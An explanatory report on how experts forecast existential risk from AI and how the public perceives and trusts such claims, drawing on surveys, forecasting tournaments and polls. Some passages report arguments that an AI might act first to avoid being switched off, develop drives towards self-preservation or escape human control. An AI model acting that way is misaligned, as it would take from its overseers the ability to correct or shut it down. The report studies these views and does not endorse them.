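# How non-specialists understand contested claims about advanced AI risk, and how to teach forecasts when experts disagree

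## What experts disagree about, and what their forecasts say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Computer scientists have written about it for decades, but it reached a wide public only in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing this risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts more than 350 AI experts and public figures among the signatories. Other researchers with equally good credentials think the danger is close to zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to such an outcome. It gives 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer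 scientist who writes about AI safety, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

Most people never see the arguments behind either number. They encounter the dispute in a headline, a classroom or a conversation, and have to interpret it without the training to check it. Psychologists and science communication researchers study how people do this, though much of their evidence comes from climate change, medicine and official statistics, where expert disagreements reached the public earlier. It helps to know first what the AI experts disagree about, because they often answer different questions.

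### Five questions in one

People run several questions together under the heading of "AI risk", including how capable AI will become, how soon, whether it could escape human control, how likely a catastrophe is, and what to do about it. An answer to one settles little about the others. Someone can expect superhuman AI within five years and still think it will be easy to control. And a person who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% may still want development to stop, because a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

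*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey to keep the questions separate. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. On capability and timing, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents about all occupations instead, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. The researchers also disagreed about what to do. About 35% would have felt most optimistic with slower AI progress, 38% with faster progress, and the rest with the current speed. But 70% wanted society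 to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

More evidence would help with some of these disagreements but not others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts disagreed about who is exposed to which risks, and better data could in principle settle that. They also disagreed about who should bear responsibility, which data can't settle because the answer depends on how one thinks blame should be divided along a supply chain.

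### What the percentage means

A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain can look back over a few hundred such days and count how many were wet. If about one in twenty was, her forecasts are well calibrated, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. There is no such record for human extinction. A 5% chance of extinction is a degree of belief. The speaker is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from twenty without looking. According to the Delphi study, subjective estimates are especially hard to calibrate when there is no historical base rate.

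A person's forecasts still have to be consistent with each other, so her probability that AI kills everyone by 2100 cannot exceed her probability that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by then. She should also revise them when she learns something relevant. A single outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

Reports usually give the median of many such numbers. If five people put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 19.2% because the 70% answer pulls it up. If that answer were 99% instead, the median would still be 5%.

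In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately report either 5% or 16%, but readers couldn't tell from either figure alone that some of these researchers see no risk while others think disaster is more likely than not.

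In his own experiment, Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human estimates. A reader who asks several chatbots may therefore believe there is a consensus, even though human experts disagree.

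The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. A separate group of 661 researchers gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the question that covered any way AI could cause those outcomes. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

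### Who counts as an expert

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes AI risk seriously, covers expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) will arrive. It finds only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The heads of AI companies see the next systems before anyone else does, but they also need to raise money, which could bias their forecasts. Published researchers understand the technology, but few have practised forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about the researchers in their own survey, which only 15% of those invited answered. Superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, were mostly tested on short-term political and economic questions, and many of them know little about AI.

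The forecasters with the best records also disagree. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had spent far more time on AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety may have known more, but people who spend their time on AI also tend to be those who already thought it important. The forecasts alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

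### The 2022 tournament and its track record

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, where "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

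Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for events after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower risks. Hadshar suggests that this may not support the sceptics, because superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

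The written arguments were mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those who were more worried replied that an AI might improve itself until new means became available, that it might act first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once. Timing explains part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. In a follow-up survey, participants made forecasts assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

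Although the two groups' probability estimates differed widely, both gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among the risks.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But the same progress in language models drove the results on all four benchmarks, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

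Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute reports this as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Researchers write effect sizes as d or g, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18, about the gap between an average performer and someone who does better than 57% of the group. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant, around the third percentile. Studies of whether an article or a talk changes people's minds use the same unit, and many of their effects are closer to 0.18 than to 1.82.

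The more accurate forecasters did not agree about the long run. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the track record gives readers little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse.

### Forecasts from 2026

All of these numbers are old for a field that moves this fast. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts, which runs the survey of researchers, repeated it in 2024, but the AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as on their way. The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts questions every month to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. (The institute had to revise its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after misdescribing one scenario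 question.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AGI forecasts that the panel made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the strict definition used, a system must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the year by which it becomes as likely as not must be later than 2050, and before 2065 on the experts' own figures.

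Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. Both groups forecast AI's level in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their expected level from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

AI nearly reached one of the forecast levels before the three-week survey closed. The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, the independent evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

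Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panel members estimated the probability of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress up to 2030, with AI still a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents these estimates alongside the tournament's answers for a catastrophe of the same size.

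| Median forecast that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Because the forecasts come from different people and assume different conditions, the table cannot show whether experts have become more or less worried. It does show that the forecasts depend heavily on the assumed speed of AI progress. Within one group of experts, forecasts of the risk by 2100 differ between slow and rapid progress nearly as much as superforecasters and AI experts differed in 2022. A figure such as "2%" or "10%" is therefore hard to interpret without the scenario it assumes.

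The panel considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

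The next survey wave, from June 16 to July 7, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median forecast for yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The panel associates both greater danger and greater gains with rapid progress, so anyone who quotes only one set of forecasts is already starting to argue for slower or faster progress.

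### Why they disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation. Some respondents who thought catastrophic risks are generally overstated still agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% held the first view and 77% the second.

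Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

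Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. The survey can't establish this, though it may be true. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the worry silly, and the safety researchers in the sample, many of them from a fellowship on the subject, already know its terms. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which leaves about 95% of the variation in that belief unexplained. Field also randomly assigned each respondent a short reading, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and no reading had a detectable effect. But only 87 people remained by that stage, split among four texts, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

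In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, then identified where optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree. Of the basic disagreements, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the p(doom) list, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and good AI systems to hold bad ones in check. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and he thinks there would be no second attempt after a failure on this scale.

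Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the language models had to reconstruct many values that people left unspoken. But the finding agrees with a more laborious study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. Koçak and colleagues note that those participants also differed over causes and forecasts more than over morals, and that months of discussion brought them little closer. Field's tool and agent views are consistent with this, since each is essentially a prediction about how advanced AI will behave.

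### Informing, persuading and teaching

How a teacher should use such material depends on whether the aim is to persuade, inform or teach. The signatories of the 2023 statement wanted to persuade readers to accept a priority, and such persuasion works if more people come to rank AI beside nuclear war. Informing works if the reader can afterwards say that the median in the 2023 survey was 5%, who gave the answers and how widely they varied, whatever she thinks of them. Teaching works if she can also take a forecast she has never seen, work out which event it concerns and by when, who made it and under what assumptions, and reach a view she can defend.

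Non-persuasive communication aims to help readers understand an issue and choose well, whatever they conclude. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a writer who reports the mean instead of the median makes the same survey sound three times as alarming without saying anything false. Non-persuasive communication can still change readers' minds, and sometimes it should. A student who believed that all AI researchers expect doom, or that none do, should reconsider after seeing answers that range from 0% to 70%.

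## What the public believes about AI risk, and whom it trusts

Many Americans already have a negative view of AI before they see an expert forecast. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year that asked adults for an overall judgement of AI. In each survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers. Opt-in polls let anyone sign up, and the people who do may be unusual or careless. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

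### Five surveys and the middle answer

Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both cover the harm and good AI does, but only Gallup let people answer that it does equal amounts of each. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the effect people expect AI to have on the United States over ten years. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked how good or bad AI is for society.

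| Survey | Adults and dates (2026) | Subject | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397, March 19–23 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Gallup | 3,270, May 4–11 | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, from McClain and Park | 3,488, June 22–28 | Concern or excitement about daily use | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
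| Ipsos, from Roser | 2,545, October 9–13 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | – | 2% "extremely good" |

The Ipsos row counts only people who chose the strongest answers. A journalist could cite the other rows to claim that 9% of Americans have a positive view of AI, or that 34% do. Much of the difference probably arises because some pollsters offer a middle answer, which between a third and a half of respondents choose.

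The middle answer may also attract more people from one side than the other. Among respondents who took a side, 81% of Gallup's were negative, compared with 62% of Quinnipiac's. Those figures would be close if the middle answer had drawn proportionally from both sides. People who mildly favour AI may be more likely to choose "equal" than people who mildly oppose it, which would make the remaining opinion look more negative. But one pollster asked about society and the other about people's own daily lives, so the answer options may explain only part of the gap.

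A person who is "equally concerned and excited" about AI may have strong hopes and strong fears, or hardly any of either. Quinnipiac University Poll avoided this problem in its March survey by asking about concern and excitement separately. Eighty percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited. The figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both.

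Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited went from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, however, the share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Individuals' views of AI changed more than the totals did. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again about four months later. The share of its full sample expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. But the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position. Many people had changed their answers in opposite directions. Opinion on a concrete local issue shifted much more over the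 same months, with opposition to new data centres in people's own area rising from 49% to 61%.

### What people expect AI to do

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked about AI's likely effects in thirteen areas. Medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. At the other extreme, 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy and 6% a positive one. Majorities expected harm to children's safety online, employment and the accuracy of news. The list did not include human survival, so respondents could be very negative about AI without having any view on existential risk.

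Job loss is the most widely shared expectation. Over periods of ten or twenty years, 79% of Gallup's respondents and 71% of Pew's expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs. But only 30% of employed respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Similarly, in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% considered it that risky for the average American. People seem to see AI as a greater danger to society than to individuals, a distinction that is hard to apply to extinction because it would kill everyone.

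The public agrees with experts about some of AI's benefits but not others. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel associated rapid AI progress with better health and greater wealth, but not with more happiness. Annenberg's respondents were also hopeful about medicine and doubtful about happiness, with 48% expecting AI to harm mental health and 17% expecting it to help. But they were more pessimistic about the economy, which only 19% expected AI to help and 38% expected it to damage. The comparison is rough, because the panel forecast measurable outcomes assuming rapid progress, while the public gave a general opinion. The two views of the economy could be compatible if people judge it by their chances of finding work rather than by total output.

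Teachers shouldn't assume that more information about AI will reduce worry. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who claimed to know hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, by 44% to 12%. In Annenberg's figures, adults who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative rather than positive effect on the country by 54% to 9%, while those who used it many times or almost daily split evenly, 29% to 29%. Unfamiliarity may not explain this gap, because people who dislike AI also have a reason not to use it.

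### Concern about human survival

The most direct question about existential risk comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second survey that year with this title, released on September 30. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Fourteen percent were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

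This 73% is the share of adults who were concerned, whereas the AI researchers' median of 5% is a probability of extinction, so comparing the two doesn't show that the public is far more pessimistic. If every adult in the country put the chance of extinction at 1%, the survey could still find that 73% were concerned.

Concern depends on how likely an outcome is, but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come, and whether worrying seems useful. Of two people who both put the risk at 2%, one may answer "very concerned" because she thinks of her children, and the other "not so concerned" because he thinks he can do nothing about it. The question also gives no date, and "could potentially threaten" requires only that the danger be possible. Roser restates the result as 73% believing that there is a risk, but the share could be higher, since some of the unconcerned may also believe in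 a small risk.

The totals change with the wording of the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction likely in a survey around the start of June. "Likely" is still vague, but most people would use it for a probability above half. So most Americans who are concerned about survival probably don't expect extinction, though the polls covered different populations a few months apart.

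Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters considered extinction likely and still did not list AI. The magazine's data director, Lakshya Jain, argues that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see an effect in their own lives. A voter may also expect extinction in the distant future, or doubt that politicians could prevent it, and reasonably care more about this year's rent.

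People also worry about different dangers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The question made people choose, so the share who worry about autonomous AI could be higher than 33%. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

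The distinction matters when explaining a forecast. Some researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI. A listener who pictures a terrorist with a chatbot will judge their estimate by the wrong evidence, such as how good the police are at catching terrorists.

Most people want more caution. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of respondents wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The AI researchers were much more divided about speed, with slightly more favouring faster progress than slower.

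### A growing difference between the parties

Until recently, Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about it, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

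Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. Reporting only the share who were at least somewhat concerned therefore understates how much the parties differ.

The same change appears in concern about existential risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 the share who worried that AI might end humanity was 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was still 44% among conservatives. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its figures for any one year are less reliable than Pew's. But the mix of people joining the panel would have to change greatly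 and suddenly to produce a 19-point rise among liberals and none among conservatives.

Which party governs may partly explain why Democrats have become more skeptical of AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats' opinions have since become much worse. In between, a Republican administration that favours deregulation and rapid AI development took office. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats have also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The timing is consistent with this explanation but can't establish the cause.

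Older political disagreements probably contribute as well. Of the thirteen areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the environment divided the parties most, with 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting AI to harm it. The gap on privacy was 9 points.

Democrats and Republicans still share some views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Seventy-six percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Neither party was widely trusted to handle AI. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more,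 and 39% thought neither could do a good job.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries answered Pew's question about the use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. IT-Online adds that a median of 42% felt both equally, and that people who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country.

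About half of adults in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) lists 16% for South Korea and 19% for India. Low concern does not always result from low awareness. A median of 14% had heard nothing at all about AI, but South Korea is one of the world's most connected countries.

Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, finds that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and has grown in some places. These questions were also about AI in general, so we can't infer from a low level of concern in South Korea what Koreans think about human extinction.

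In an international poll from June 2026 (GZERO Media, 2026), loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", so the idea is familiar well beyond the US. But the poll also found a growing gap between countries, so a lesson that starts from American worries may confuse students in Seoul or Delhi.

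### Trust in AI scientists

People who can't check an argument about AI have to decide how far to trust the person making it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, measured several kinds of trust at once. They asked random samples of American adults to rate scientists on thirteen statements, from 1 to 5. The statements belong to five factors:

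- Credibility covers whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence covers whether they avoid unintended consequences, avoid cutting corners and don't feel superior to others.
- Unbiasedness is about keeping their own biases out of their conclusions.
- Self-correction is about catching mistakes, taking responsibility for them and preventing fraud.
- Benefit is about whether the work helps the country and the respondent personally.

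About 1,700 people rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025, and about 1,500 rated climate scientists in November 2023. Higher scores are more favourable, and 3 is the midpoint.

| Statement and factor | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent (credibility) | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy (credibility) | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
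| Share my values (credibility) | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences (prudence) | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners (prudence) | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased in their area (unbiasedness) | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Catch mistakes (self-correction) | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Benefit me (benefit) | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall rating of the three. Walter and colleagues attribute this to perceptions of their prudence, specifically the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That item was AI scientists' lowest-scoring in both years of the study, at 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. The belief is understandable, because AI companies release systems to hundreds of millions of people and discover many of the effects afterwards, whereas a vaccine researcher's mistakes usually come to light in a trial.

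But prudence is only part of the explanation. People give scientists of every kind a low score for unintended consequences, and the 2025 gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59) than for unintended consequences (0.52). The gap for cutting corners, which is also part of prudence, was only 0.11. People worry about the unintended consequences of AI scientists' work and also doubt whose interests those scientists serve.

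People have much less doubt about AI scientists' ability. Competence was AI scientists' highest score, only 0.26 below the score for scientists in general. Listing a speaker's qualifications therefore supports a point most people already accept, and does little for a listener who doubts the speaker's values.

Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of other scientists. On the combined five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists the difference was 0.28, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Ideology explained about 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists and 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in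 General*, Walter concludes that AI has not been politicised in the US, "at least not yet".

That qualification was wise, because the data predate the party difference of 2026 and concern scientists, not the technology. Liberals rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did, but a Democrat can think well of the researchers and still fear what companies will do with their work. We also can't tell from the study whom people imagined when they read "AI scientists". They may have thought of university professors or heads of AI companies, and the public could have very different opinions of the two.

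### Warnings from people the public distrusts

People trust AI company leaders less, as far as answers to different questions can be compared. In its September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in these leaders (45% have none at all and 29% have not so much), while only 3% trust them a lot. Trust in businesses in general is only slightly higher. Gallup found that 27% of adults trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, this share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and 41% now have no trust at all in businesses to do so.

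Yet some of the best-known warnings come from these same leaders. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even the heads of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. When listeners distrust the person giving a warning, they can interpret it in at least three ways. They may dismiss it as advertising for a supposedly all-powerful product, believe it because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or distrust the speaker more because he is building the thing he calls dangerous.

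Many Americans who distrust AI company leaders are still concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73% of the sample were concerned about human survival and 74% of the same sample had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% must be in both groups. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, goes further and reads a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings of destruction.

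These polls can't show that the warnings persuaded people. Someone may have got the idea that AI is dangerous from a film or a news report, or reached it without any forecast. A person who thinks that AI scientists cause unintended consequences and that company leaders can't be relied on already has a reason to believe it.

Quinnipiac's September survey came after a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, about the same as the 55% in March. The March survey had no question about human survival, so we cannot tell from these two surveys whether concern about that had grown.

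Students may wrongly judge the forecast by its most famous spokesman. Company leaders need to raise money, which is a reason to be cautious about their warnings. Their reassurances call for equal caution, because they also profit if regulators stay away. These incentives are not a reason to ignore the 5% median, which came from published researchers. Many of those researchers also have ties to industry, but far fewer have a company's share price to protect.

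Students looking for a neutral source may ask a chatbot. Half of the adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey had used AI to research topics they were curious about, though only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. A chatbot also isn't an independent source on AI risk, since an AI company made it.

None of these surveys asked how much people believe a warning once they know who gave it. We can't infer this from general distrust, because someone can distrust a company leader's motives and still think the leader knows what the company's systems can do. Experiments that vary the speaker's interests while keeping the message the same are a better way to find out.

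## How laypeople explain expert disagreement and decide whom to believe

Suppose a newspaper reader sees p(doom) figures from two computer scientists: Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe, and LeCun, who almost rules it out. She can't check either figure, so she looks for a reason why they differ so much, and the reason she settles on affects whom she believes. If she decides that one of them doesn't know the subject, she will discount his view and lean towards the other's. If she thinks both are promoting their own interests, she may ignore both. If she thinks the question is too hard for anyone to answer at present, she may respect both men but rely on neither figure.

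Psychologists have studied how laypeople reason about expert disagreement mainly by using disputes about subjects other than AI, such as salt, marijuana and dark matter. No one seems to have asked laypeople why AI experts disagree about existential risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts such as LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, contributes to the public's conflicted view of AI. That is plausible, but the surveys it cites can only show that the public is divided, and people may have other reasons for their views.

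### Three explanations for a dispute

Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, built a questionnaire to measure how Americans explain scientific disputes. Its 17 possible causes fall into three groups:

- Process and competence: scientists use different methods, or differ in skill, credentials and experience.
- Interests and values: scientists want money, promotion or recognition, go along with close colleagues, or reach conclusions that suit their politics.
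- Complexity and uncertainty: the topic is too complex or unpredictable for clear results.

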